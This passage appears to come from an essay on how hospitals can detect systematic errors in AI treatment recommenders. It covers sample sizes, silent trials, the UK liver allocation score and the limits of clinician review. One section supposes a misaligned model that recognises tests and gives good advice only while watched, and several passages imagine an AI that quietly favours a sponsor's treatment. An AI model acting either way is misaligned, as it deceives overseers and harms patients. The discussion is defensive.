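There is little direct evidence. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, every physician answered before seeing the LLM's answer, and they still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the LLM disagreed. The study had no comparison group that saw the LLM's answer from the start, so it can't show whether answering first made physicians more resistant. The insulin study has the same limitation, since its clinicians also all chose a dose alone first.

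Recording a decision before seeing the AI's advice at least shows what the AI changed. In Chanda and colleagues' study, 110 wrong answers became right after the physicians saw the LLM's advice, and 23 right answers became wrong. Nobody could have counted these changes if the physicians had recorded only their final answers. The procedure takes time, though, and a generalist who needs specialist advice may not have a useful first opinion to record.

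It also would not have given the physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments the evidence they lacked. To discover that the labels were wrong, they needed to treat enough patients labelled as having low sensitivity and not treat enough patients labelled as highly sensitive. With real patients, a doctor who believes a recommendation to treat can't ethically withhold the treatment just to test the recommendation. A hospital can look for both kinds of cases across many doctors, since some will have departed from the AI's advice for other reasons.

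## How an institution can detect systematic error

A hospital can pool cases from all its clinicians and arrange for some patients to receive care without the AI. Both give it a better chance than any one doctor has of finding a systematic error. That chance depends mainly on the number of patients, and the hospital often needs more than people expect.

### How many patients a comparison needs

Suppose 10% of patients normally have a complication after a procedure, and relying on an AI to select the patients raises the rate to 15%. The hospital compares a group whose doctors use the AI with a group whose doctors do not. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if the AI makes no difference (the significance level), and it wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the power). The number of patients it needs in each group is roughly

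n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.15 − 0.10)²

1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The middle bracket reflects how much the two rates vary by chance, and the last bracket contains the difference the hospital wants to detect. The result is 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or 682. A slightly more exact formula gives 686, so the hospital needs about 685 patients in each group.

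A cardiologist who sees 100 such patients a year, half of them with the AI's help, would need almost 14 years to reach that number. In the first year, she could expect seven or eight complications with the AI and five without it, a gap that chance alone often produces.

The hospital needs many more patients to detect harm that falls on one subgroup. Suppose the rate rises from 10% to 15% only for patients with kidney disease, who make up a tenth of all patients. The overall rate then rises to 10.5%. The sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting a difference one-tenth the size requires almost a hundred times as many patients.

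| Who is harmed, and what the hospital compares | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Everyone; all patients | 685 |
| One patient in ten; all patients | 58,000 |
| One patient in ten; only the affected subgroup | 6,850, to find 685 in the subgroup |
| One patient in ten; 20 possible subgroups of that size | 13,000, to find 1,300 in each subgroup |

The last row is the most realistic, because a hospital seldom knows in advance which patients an error affects. If it tested 20 subgroups at the usual 5% level, it would expect one false alarm even if the AI were harmless. The hospital therefore has to test each subgroup at a stricter level (here 0.25%), which nearly doubles the number of patients it needs.

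Larger harms can be detected with fewer patients. If complications in the subgroup rose from 10% to 30%, about 60 of those patients in each group would be enough. Instead of using a comparison group, the hospital could also use its own complication rate from earlier years. If it knew that rate precisely, it would need about 315 patients treated with the AI to detect a rise from 10% to 15%. But a new surgeon or sicker patients could cause the same rise.

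### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the hospital runs the model on current patients' data but hides its recommendations from the clinicians treating those patients. Before the trial, staff choose one version of the model to use throughout and decide which results they will compare. The model receives each patient's data when a clinician would use its advice, and the hospital stores each recommendation with the time it was made. Months later, staff compare the recommendations with what happened, for all patients and for each subgroup.

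The model cannot influence treatment during the trial, so its predictions cannot become self-fulfilling, as the radiotherapy model's did. The trial may show that a blood result usually arrives too late for the model to use, or that the predictions are too low for patients with kidney disease. It also shows how often the model would have recommended a procedure that the hospital's doctors did not choose.

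A silent run is also useful after software changes. The *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025) from NHS Blood and Transplant, which manages organ donation in the UK, reports that a September 2019 update to the kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver scheme. The change altered how many patients appeared on the list for a named offer and remained in place for eight days. Running the updated software silently beside the old version could have revealed the difference before it affected any offers.

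Silent trials are much less informative about benefit. If the model recommends ablation and the cardiologist chooses drugs, nobody learns how the patient would have done with ablation, so the trial cannot show which choice was better. It also cannot show how doctors would respond to the advice if they saw it.

### Randomised and staged introduction

To find out whether the AI helps patients, the hospital can randomly assign where it is used and compare outcomes with and without it. It could randomise individual patients, but a doctor who uses the AI for some patients could apply its suggestions to the rest. Randomising doctors or clinics reduces this problem but requires more patients, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results. If each doctor treats 100 patients and 1% of the variation in outcomes comes from differences between doctors, randomising by doctor requires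 1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99 times as many patients as randomising individually.

A hospital group that plans to give the AI to all its clinics can introduce it to a few at a time, in random order. Researchers compare each clinic's results before and after the switch. The clinics still waiting show what would have changed anyway, such as a rise in chest infections during winter.

These designs can detect harm from any cause, whether the AI learned a mistake from old records, favours a sponsor's drug or gives good advice that doctors misunderstand. But the overall result does not identify the cause, and it can hide harm to a small subgroup. It also covers only the outcomes that the researchers chose to measure. If an AI steered patients towards an expensive procedure that worked no better than tablets, a trial that measured only survival would not detect this.

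### Evidence from clinics in Nairobi

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes a study of an LLM in ordinary use at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a supervised internship. The tool, AI Consult, checks the record in the background. It shows a green light if it finds no problem and a yellow light for a moderate concern, which the clinician may ignore. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

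The study covered 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 clinics, and about half of the clinicians had AI Consult. Independent physicians who reviewed records of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The tool prevented a treatment error in about one in 14 visits, according to the study. Together, these figures imply that the reviewers found treatment errors in about 55% of visits without the tool and 48% with it.

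The effect on patients is less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. This difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a real difference of that size. By the formula above, reliably detecting a fall from 4.3% to 3.8% would take about 24,000 patients in each group, more per group than the study included. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so fewer errors may only slightly change how many feel better.

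The reviewers also had to judge care from the written record. AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill in missing details, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. This explanation is most plausible for history-taking errors, which had the largest reduction, 32%. It is less convincing for the fall in inappropriate prescriptions, because a reviewer can see those on the drug list.

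The measured error rate can also depend on who reviews the visits. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 found 22% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, while the physicians found 13% fewer. AI Consult ran on another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, and the two models may have applied similar standards of care. Seven of the study's 18 authors worked for OpenAI and ten for Penda, so most had employers with an interest in a good result. Using independent physicians as reviewers partly addresses that concern.

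Korom and colleagues found no safety reports in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm. Such reports cover only harm that somebody notices, so a systematic error in treatment could easily go unreported.

### Recording the clinician's decision first

When clinicians record a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, as in Chanda and colleagues' study, a hospital can check whether the AI tends to change decisions in one direction. Staff store the first decision, the AI's recommendation, the final decision and, later, the outcome, then count the changes in each direction. Suppose cardiologists change 200 of 2,000 decisions after seeing the AI's advice, 150 from drugs to ablation and 50 from ablation to drugs. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would almost never happen, so the AI is pushing decisions towards ablation.

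The system's push toward more ablations may be good for patients if the cardiologists were previously too cautious. The hospital needs outcome data or an expert review to judge that, but it can use the records to decide where to look. If most of the extra ablations went to patients with generous insurance, for example, it should investigate the system's aims as well as its accuracy.

Clinicians' first decisions, made before they see the AI's advice, become less independent of the AI over time. At Penda, among clinicians who had AI Consult, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study. These clinicians had learned to avoid the alerts. This helps if the alerts are right, but clinicians could learn a systematic mistake in the same way. They would then agree with the AI before seeing its advice, and the hospital would count fewer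 and fewer decisions changed afterward.

### Expert review of a random sample

Hospitals often review only the cases in which a clinician overruled the AI, because those appear most likely to contain a mistake. This misses every case in which the clinician and the AI agreed on the wrong decision. Suppose they agree on 900 of 1,000 patients, and 5% of those shared decisions are wrong. In the other 100 cases, the AI is wrong half the time. Reviewing only the disagreements would find 50 of the AI's errors and miss 45.

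A better procedure is to review the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements. Two specialists read each case separately, without knowing which plan came from the AI, and decide what they would have done. Hiding the source matters because automation bias can affect reviewers too. In this example, a random sample of 200 agreements would contain about ten errors, from which the hospital could estimate the number of errors in all 900.

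Penda reviewed an earlier version of AI Consult in this way, one that clinicians had to open themselves. Penda's quality team took 100 random cases and compared the notes written before the AI's response, the response, and the final notes. The team scored the responses from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding), giving 64 a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3. The remaining case had too little information to score.

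Finding no harmful responses among 99 is reassuring, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, because at that rate a sample of 99 would have about a 5% chance of containing none. Penda has over 1,000 visits a day, and clinicians used the earlier version in about 60% of them. At 600 uses a day, a 3% rate would mean 18 harmful responses daily. A random sample can also easily miss an error that affects few patients. If only 1% of patients have the relevant condition, a sample of 100 will contain one on average and often none, so the hospital should sample separately from groups it is worried about.

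Reviewers can apply medical knowledge that is missing from outcome data, but they share their profession's mistakes. Specialists who had followed the radiotherapy centre's policy for years might have approved every recommendation not to treat fast-growing tumours.

### Changing one attribute: the UK liver scheme

A hospital can also change one attribute in many patients' data and compare the model's outputs, the method that revealed the effects of patients' income and wording. Specialists decide beforehand whether the change should affect the output, and in which direction. If the model is an LLM, staff run each version several times. The method doesn't require data on patient outcomes or access to the model's workings, so a hospital can use it before any patient is harmed.

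Researchers used it to explain a problem with how the UK allocated livers for transplant. On 20 March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant began offering most livers from donors who had died of brain injury to named patients on a national list. For each liver, a statistical model gave every suitable patient a Transplant Benefit Score, which was their predicted survival with the transplant minus their predicted survival without it. The British Liver Trust explains that the score changes with every liver because it depends on the donor as well as the patient. The patient with the highest score received the first offer.

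In a 2023 letter to The Lancet, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues simulated patients with chronic liver disease and then added liver cancer to their records. This made the patients less likely to receive a liver offer, because the model predicted that cancer would help them survive longer without a transplant. The researchers put the relative effect of a small cancer at 2.08 and a large one at 1.49, where 1 would mean no difference.

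In a simplified example, a patient would live for 4.5 of the next five years with a transplant. If the patient does not have cancer, the model predicts one year of survival without a transplant, so the score is the difference, 3.5. If the patient has cancer, the model predicts two years without a transplant, and the score falls to 2.5.

Because of the error, the model rarely gave livers to patients with cancer in the scheme's first three years, excluding a pause during the Covid-19 pandemic. These patients were 1.58 times as likely as patients with chronic liver disease alone to leave the waiting list because they had died or become too ill (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.06).

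In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues suggest how the error arose. The developers had built separate models for patients with and without cancer, from different groups of patients. Those with cancer may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each model could look reasonable alone, and the contradiction appeared only when someone put the same patient through both. The error resembles that of the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective, but here the problem was hard to see even though anyone could read the equations.

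According to a comment on the essay, other specialists defended the scheme in The Lancet, replying that young patients with cancer often have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That could justify making some of them wait, but it doesn't explain why adding cancer to an otherwise identical record should lengthen a patient's predicted life.

Testing on new data had not prevented the problem. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers simulated allocation on patients whose data had not been used to build the models. NHS Blood and Transplant's routine monitoring did record the poor outcomes for patients with cancer, and the organisation re-estimated the score on 4 October 2022, five months before the letter appeared. By then, the original version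 had been in place for four and a half years. In May 2023, the organisation also set the effect of one other factor, whether the patient was in hospital, to zero.

### What remained after the correction

Correcting the cancer prediction left another fault in place. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists increasing the number of life-years gained from transplants as one purpose of the scheme. But the score counts only the first five years, because the developers lacked longer follow-up data. Suppose a 30-year-old would live six years without a transplant and 36 with one, while a 65-year-old would live one year without it and 11 with it. The younger patient would gain 30 years and the older one ten. But the score would give the younger patient a gain of 5 − 5 = 0 years and the older patient a gain of 5 − 1 = 4.

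Narayanan and colleagues report that a patient group had warned of this in 2015, three years before the scheme began. A 31-year-old patient with cystic fibrosis also discovered how the score treated younger patients by trying different values in a web calculator that one of the Edinburgh researchers had built. She did not need to understand the score's equations to see this.

Checking the accuracy of the predictions would not have exposed the cap. A model can predict five-year survival perfectly and still rank patients in the wrong order if the aim is to save the most years of life. A reviewer who changed only a patient's age would see the score rise with age, but would have to compare this with the scheme's purpose to recognise a fault. Some might consider the pattern fair because older patients can have a more urgent need.

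In April 2025, seven patient organisations asked in a joint response, PSC Support's *NLOS Review*, whether the correction for cancer had worked. They also called for independent review of the score and more weight on life-years beyond the first five. A draft of the scheme's formal review followed in September. In its *NLOS* response to the draft, PSC Support welcomed proposals to stop using age without adjustment, include quality of life and let patients appeal, but was concerned that changes agreed earlier had gone unimplemented for more than five years. In late 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant was still helping to evaluate and introduce the changes.

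The overall results would have given little reason to suspect these faults. According to NHS Blood and Transplant, between 6% and 12% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the waiting list, depending on the year of the scheme. The rate had been 10% to 11% beforehand. A hospital that watched only this overall rate could have concluded that the scheme was working about as well as before, or better, while patients with cancer were losing their chance of a liver.

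Altering one attribute at a time also has limits. An error might appear only when two attributes occur together, and the liver score's 28 donor and patient characteristics form 378 pairs. An LLM that reads free text has no fixed list of attributes to alter. Some changes create impossible patients, such as a man with a record of pregnancy, and a strange output for such a patient may not predict the outputs for real ones.

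### Comparison with an independently built model

A hospital can check a model against a second one that another team built with different data. It runs both models on the same patients, records where they disagree and asks specialists to investigate. This would have been useful in the liver case. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* describes a single model, built on data from American patients, that scores people with and without liver cancer. In those data, average survival without a transplant was always lower for patients with cancer. Comparing this model with the UK one would have shown a disagreement to investigate, although differences between the two countries' waiting lists could have explained some of it.

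Comparing two models exposes more of their errors when they make different mistakes. Suppose each is wrong about ten patients in 100. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be wrong about only one patient on average, so the comparison will expose nine of the first model's ten errors. If they share eight errors, it will expose only two. Two LLMs trained on the same articles and guidelines may be closer to the second case, even if rival companies sell them.

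It also matters whether the same interests shaped the models being compared. Comparing a model with one from a company that has no stake in ablation could reveal that the first model favours it. Two models trained on hospitals' past decisions might both favour ablation if all of those hospitals earned more from procedures, so comparing them might not reveal the bias.

### Judging a treatment policy from past records

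Hospitals already have records of many treatments and outcomes, and testing an AI on them would be much cheaper than running a trial. This approach, called off-policy evaluation, estimates how patients would have done under a new treatment policy using data from patients whose clinicians followed a different one. Importance sampling is one of the most widely used techniques, according to *Computational medication regimen for Parkinson's disease using reinforcement learning*.

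The technique gives more weight to patients whose clinicians did what the new policy would have done. Suppose 100 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have similar records. Doctors gave 80 of them a low dose of a drug that raises blood pressure, and 64 survived. They gave the other 20 a high dose, and 12 survived. An AI would give everyone the low dose. To estimate how many patients would have survived under the AI's policy, researchers ignore the high-dose patients and weight each low-dose patient by 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, so that the 80 stand in for all 100. The estimate is 64 × 1.25 = 80 survivors, four more than the 76 who survived.

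This estimate, like the treatment-effect models that learn from hospital records, is reliable only if the records contain every factor that influenced the choice of dose and also affects survival. Suppose doctors gave the high dose to the 20 patients whose skin looked mottled, a sign of failing circulation that nobody entered in the record. With a low dose, only six of those 20 would have survived. The AI's policy would then have saved 64 + 6 = 70 patients, six fewer than the doctors saved, although the estimate from the records was four more. A larger database would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

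A second problem is that sepsis treatment involves many decisions. If doctors adjust the dose every four hours for three days, they make 18 decisions. Even if each decision independently had an 80% chance of matching the AI's policy, every decision would match for only about 18 patients in 1,000. The estimate would depend heavily on those few patients.

Both problems affected the debate over the AI Clinician, which a team led from Imperial College London published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. The system used reinforcement learning, a method that searches for the sequence of actions with the best expected reward, in this case survival. It learned from American intensive care records and recommended doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure for each patient. The team estimated that the system's policy was better than the clinicians', and reported that deaths were lowest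 among patients whose actual doses matched the system's recommendations.

The second finding, that mortality was lower where doctors and the AI agreed on doses, could occur even if the AI's doses had no advantage. Patients who are recovering as expected may receive standard doses, while those who are deteriorating receive unusual ones. Doctors and the AI would then agree more often on patients who were already likely to survive. Critics also doubted the evaluation method. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* points out that a policy of giving critically ill patients no treatment can receive an excellent score.

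Suppose 80 moderately ill patients and 20 critically ill patients were all treated, and 72 of the first group and 8 of the second survived. The real survival rate was 80%. A new policy would treat only the moderately ill. Because every critically ill patient was treated, none of their records match the new policy, so they all receive a weight of zero and their 12 deaths are left out of the calculation. If researchers average over the remaining patients, the policy appears to have a survival rate of 72 out of 80, or 90%.

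Five years after the AI Clinician, Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, still described evaluation as a severe challenge and proposed another method based on past records. *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy* also reported lower estimated mortality under the algorithm's policy than under the clinicians'. The algorithm's developers called their work exploratory and wanted to validate the model on outside data before evaluating it at the bedside.

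Past records can help a hospital reject a poor policy or choose which one to test in a trial. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* compared its policy with the physicians' choices, with random choices and with always using the most common setting. A hospital could add an obviously dangerous policy, such as withholding all treatment, to such a comparison. If the dangerous policy scored well, the hospital would know not to trust the score the same method gave the AI.

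### If a model behaves differently when tested

These methods can mislead a hospital if the model behaves differently in use than it did in testing. This could happen because the supplier updated the model or because the test left out a standing instruction. A misaligned model might also recognise a test and give good advice only while it lasts. Tests with altered cases are the easiest to recognise, because a series of patients who are identical except for their insurance would look unlike ordinary work. Silent trials are harder to recognise, as long as the model receives exactly the data it would receive in use and nothing in the data reveals the trial.

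Hidden tests, as in the theory of Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, make it harder for a model to behave well only when someone is checking. Reading a model's internal states may also help. *What the model knows but does not say* (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal states sometimes revealed problems that were not apparent from its answers.

Measuring patients' outcomes during routine use depends less on whether the model can recognise a test, but if the measurement is a trial that ends, the model's later behaviour goes unchecked. The hospital could instead keep randomising one patient in ten to care without the AI. To detect a rise in complications from 10% to 15%, it would need about 330 patients without the AI and 2,940 with it, more than twice the total needed with two equal groups. If the AI was helping, one patient in ten would also miss the benefit for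 as long as the check continued.

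## When acting on an unverifiable recommendation is justified

A hospital that runs all of these checks still will not be certain whether a recommendation serves the patient. Clinicians have never needed certainty to treat patients, so the practical question is how much evidence or protection is enough. Defenders of medical AI usually say it is enough that patients did better in a trial when clinicians used the system, or that a clinician reviews each recommendation before anyone acts on it.

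### The argument from proven outcomes

1. Clinicians rightly prescribe drugs that trials have shown to work, even when nobody knows how they work.
2. Researchers can test an AI recommender in the same way, by comparing patients whose clinicians use it with patients whose clinicians do not.
3. Therefore, if patients do better with the recommender, clinicians may act on its advice without understanding how it produces that advice.

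*“Just” accuracy?* summarises a version of an argument by the philosopher Alex John London, who observes that doctors often cannot explain why a treatment works. The usual example is lithium, which psychiatrists have prescribed for decades to stabilise mood although why it works remains uncertain. London concludes that accuracy supported by evidence matters most in a medical AI.

History gives this view some support, because trials have sometimes been a better guide than explanations that satisfied experts. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would prevent recurrence, until trials showed the theory was false. Researchers had good reasons to expect beta-carotene to prevent lung cancer, but in a large trial the people who took it with a form of vitamin A had more cancers and more deaths.

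Trial results can support using a system even when nobody can check its aims, because a trial measures what happens to patients whatever the system aims at. Suppose that in a trial, 60 of 100 patients do well with ordinary care, and 70 of 100 do well with a recommender that slightly favours a sponsor's drug. Clinicians would have a sound reason to use the recommender, but the trial would not show that 75 would have done well if it had been unbiased.

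### Updates and new settings

An AI system changes whenever its supplier updates it, whereas lithium carbonate is the same compound in every pharmacy and will be the same next year. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested Google's medical chatbot AMIE on 100 patients at a Boston clinic. After 50 conversations they replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, because the system had become slow. They expected little loss of quality, but their results come from two different systems.

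Repeating a trial after each update is rarely practical. By the earlier calculation, a hospital needs about 685 patients in each group to detect a rise in complications from 10% to 15%. If it treats 1,370 suitable patients a year, filling both groups will take at least a year. A supplier that updates the model every six months will therefore replace each version before the hospital can finish testing it.

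Drug regulators normally let a manufacturer sell a generic copy of an approved drug without repeating the original trials if it shows that the body absorbs the copy in the same way. A hospital could similarly compare a new version of a recommender with the version tested in a trial by running both on the same 1,000 past cases. If only 20 recommendations changed, specialists could review all 20. If 300 changed, the hospital would effectively have a new system, and the old trial would provide little evidence about it.

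Moving a recommender to another hospital raises the same difficulty. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* presents London's argument alongside the rebuttal that the results of drug trials usually carry over to ordinary care, whereas a machine learning model can fail at another hospital in the same city because the patients or their data differ. This weakens the analogy with drugs, but the argument still holds for a hospital that tests a fixed version of the model on its own patients.

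### Patients hidden in the average

A recommender can pass a trial while harming some of the patients in it, because a trial measures the average effect. For example, the recommender could increase good results from 540 to 600 among 900 patients without kidney disease, but reduce them from 60 to 45 among 100 patients with it.

A drug could produce the same figures, so defenders can fairly reply that this is a weakness of trials in general. But although doctors do not know why lithium stabilises mood, they know that the kidneys remove it from the body and that too much is toxic. They can therefore predict that kidney disease makes it dangerous, and they monitor its level with blood tests. Clinicians who use an opaque recommender may have no comparable knowledge of where it is likely to fail.

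*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* argues that hospitals let only specialists operate radiography machines because somebody has to understand how the machines can go wrong. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* replies that clinicians rely on MRI scans and paracetamol without fully understanding either, and that their own decisions, such as whom to admit to intensive care, rest partly on intuition. These positions are compatible, because a doctor who orders an MRI scan does not need to understand the physics as long as someone at the hospital knows which patients cannot safely be scanned. Similarly, a hospital could learn which patients an AI recommender is unsafe for by testing it on different kinds of patient, even if nobody could explain its reasoning.

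Unlike a drug, an AI recommender also influences which patients receive a treatment. A recommender that favoured well-insured patients could improve the average result while a small group of poorly insured patients did worse. A hospital that is unsure whose interests a system serves therefore needs separate results for the groups a sponsor might neglect, as well as for those at most medical risk.

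### Does the physician owe the patient an explanation?

Some critics would object even to a recommender with excellent results in every group. Chan (2023) argues in *Black-box assisted medical decisions* that doctors owe patients effective care that respects their dignity and autonomy, and that to provide it they must be able to explain a diagnosis or treatment recommendation. Patients who understand a bad diagnosis are less likely to deny it, and those who know why the doctor chose a treatment can weigh it against the alternatives and are more likely to continue with it when side effects begin.

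A trial can measure the part of this argument that concerns effectiveness. Suppose an opaque recommender picks the better treatment for 90 patients in 100, but a fifth of them give it up because nobody can tell them why they need it. That leaves 72 who complete the better treatment. If an explainable recommender picks correctly for only 85, but just a tenth of them give up, 76 or 77 complete it. The explainable system would do better in a trial that followed patients to the end of treatment, so Chan's point is a reason to test the whole course of care and not just the software's accuracy.

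A good outcome does not show that a patient's dignity and autonomy were respected, because a patient can do well and still have had no real say in the decision. How much a doctor must explain depends on the decision. The cardiologist in the ablation example can describe the procedure, its risks, the trial results and the option of taking drugs instead, even if she cannot say why the software ranked ablation first. Chan accepts that a physician could describe the drawbacks of each option, but doubts that a patient can give informed consent without knowing the reasons for the recommendation or for the predicted chance of success.

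That doubt is weaker when the doctor would have offered both treatments anyway, since the patient can choose according to her own priorities, and stronger when the software's ranking is the only reason to prefer one. The cardiologist could then say only that patients did better in a trial when doctors followed this system. Psychiatrists say much the same about lithium, and many patients find that enough, but a doctor can say it only if such a trial exists.

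Chan allows doctors to use an opaque system in two situations. In the first, the system works as a "co-pilot", like a spellchecker whose corrections the writer can recognise as right. A reminder about a forgotten blood test fits this description well, but a choice between ablation and drugs fits it less well, because the cardiologist can confirm that ablation is a reasonable option but not that this patient would do better with it. In the second, the patient's condition is so desperate that the possible benefit outweighs the loss of explanation. These patients have fewer good alternatives, but they can still lose their last months at home to a futile treatment, and a company that sold an expensive last-resort drug would profit from these cases.

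### When the clinician and the AI disagree

If a doctor and an AI still disagree after the doctor has consulted a colleague, Chan thinks the doctor may either follow their own judgement or tell the patient about the disagreement, explain that the AI's reasoning is opaque, and let the patient decide. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) cites evidence that AI systems alone can outperform people who have access to the same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks. This is evidence against the first option, although the paper adds that such tasks do not cover the breadth of clinical practice.

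In the earlier example, a doctor alone picks the better treatment for 80 patients in 100, and an AI does so for 90. If there are only two treatments and the errors are unrelated, the doctor and the AI will disagree about 26 patients, and the AI will be right about 18 of them. The doctor therefore does better to defer to the AI than to overrule it, but consulting a second doctor can improve the results further. If the second doctor is as good as the first and gives an independent opinion, and the majority decides, about 93 patients get the better treatment. Chan's advice to consult a colleague is therefore valuable, provided the colleague forms a view before hearing the AI's and the first doctor accepts being outvoted.

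The calculation changes if the AI may favour one treatment. Suppose 50 of the 100 patients need ablation and the other 50 would do better on drugs. All ten of the AI's errors are recommendations of ablation for patients in the second group, while the doctor is still wrong about one patient in five in each group.

| Disagreement | Patients | AI is right about |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends ablation, doctor prefers drugs | 18 | 10 |
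| AI recommends drugs, doctor prefers ablation | 8 | 8 |

The AI is as accurate as before, but the doctor should treat its advice differently depending on what it recommends. When it advises against the treatment its supplier profits from, the doctor should usually defer. When it recommends that treatment, it is right only slightly more than half the time, so a second opinion is worth the delay. A doctor can use this rule without proof that the AI is biased, but has to know who would profit from each recommendation.

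### The argument from clinician review

The other main defence of acting on unverifiable advice relies on the clinician instead of a trial:

1. A clinician sees each recommendation before anyone acts on it.
2. The clinician can recognise a harmful recommendation.
3. The clinician is free to reject it.
4. Therefore, harmful recommendations do not reach patients.

In *Clinician in the loop*, published in The BMJ in May 2026, Toro-Tobon criticizes this reasoning. Toro-Tobon notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs. Toro-Tobon argues that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who already work at the limits of their time and attention and cannot reliably catch the errors of complex systems.

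Its main example concerns the freedom to reject advice. A specialist examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags the cyst as probable cancer. If she accepts the warning, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she rejects it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy, and she may be liable if the tool turns out to be right. She is free to reject the warning, but accepting it is easier and safer for her. This kind of review is likely to let through unnecessary care more often than failures to provide needed care.

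Clinicians also may not see every recommendation. In the Boston study, doctors were supposed to read a transcript and summary of each patient's conversation with AMIE before the appointment, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they had not had a chance to do so. Clinicians who do see a harmful recommendation may not recognise it as harmful. In the reliance experiments described earlier, physicians often gave up correct answers when an AI contradicted them.

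*Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh, 2026), a viewpoint in The Lancet, calls clinician oversight of medical AI symbolic because time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints reduce it to cursory approval. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a proposal under which effective oversight requires clinicians to have knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. A hospital can provide the last three, but it cannot tell clinicians what a system's aims are when it does not know them itself.

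These criticisms show that review does not guarantee safety, but it can still reduce harm. If 30 recommendations in 1,000 were harmful and clinicians stopped 20 of them, 10 would reach patients instead of 30.

### The best case for review

Google has tried to design a review process that gives clinicians enough time and information. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of AMIE that interviews patients by text but may not offer a diagnosis or plan. A second AI agent screens each reply and removes any individual medical advice. AMIE then writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician later reads both alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

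The researchers tested the design on 60 invented cases with patient actors. For comparison, a group of primary care physicians with little experience and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same job as the AI, AMIE, under the same restrictions. The overseeing physicians did not know who had done each interview. They approved 93.3% of AMIE's messages, with or without edits. The share was the same for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 80% for the less experienced physicians. Independent physicians rated AMIE's results highest in overall quality. Overseeing AMIE took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

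The results are less encouraging about the value of the review itself. The physicians' edits did not improve the quality of AMIE's diagnoses in 93.3% of cases and reduced it in 21.7%. The independent physicians judged the overseer's decision appropriate in only half of AMIE's cases. These results may not all reflect poor review, since many of the diagnoses were already good, which left little to improve, and some overseers edited for brevity or billing, which the raters may not have valued. But the overseers also found the work demanding, and AMIE's long notes took more effort to review.

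The overseers reliably corrected invented or misremembered facts. In one case, AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A physician could find that mistake by reading the transcript, but the transcript does not contain answers to questions AMIE never asked. On average, AMIE covered only 64% of the warning signs listed for each case. That was more than either human group covered, and a good clinician would not ask about every sign. Still, a biased system could shape the decision through its choice of questions, and the physician would see a complete and accurate record of a one-sided interview. Vedadi and colleagues did not plant harmful or biased plans among the cases, so the 93.3% approval rate does not show whether the overseers would have caught one.

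The Boston study used real patients, who talked to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A supervising physician watched by video, ready to stop the conversation if it threatened to cause harm or distress. No supervisor had to stop any of the 100 conversations, though with a sample that small, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. On three occasions a supervisor added a remark, for example to explain when the patient should seek emergency care. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments.

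For treatment, the study offers much less support. Independent physicians rated AMIE's management plans about as appropriate and safe as the doctors' plans, but less practical and less cost-effective. The researchers did not show AMIE's plans to the patients or their doctors, so the study could not test whether doctors would have caught a bad one. Even so, in 25 of the 44 surveys from doctors who had read AMIE's material, the doctor said it had definitely or probably changed what they did. Having a physician watch every conversation is also too expensive for routine use, and Google's other design tries to avoid that cost.

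### What clinicians would accept, and who is liable

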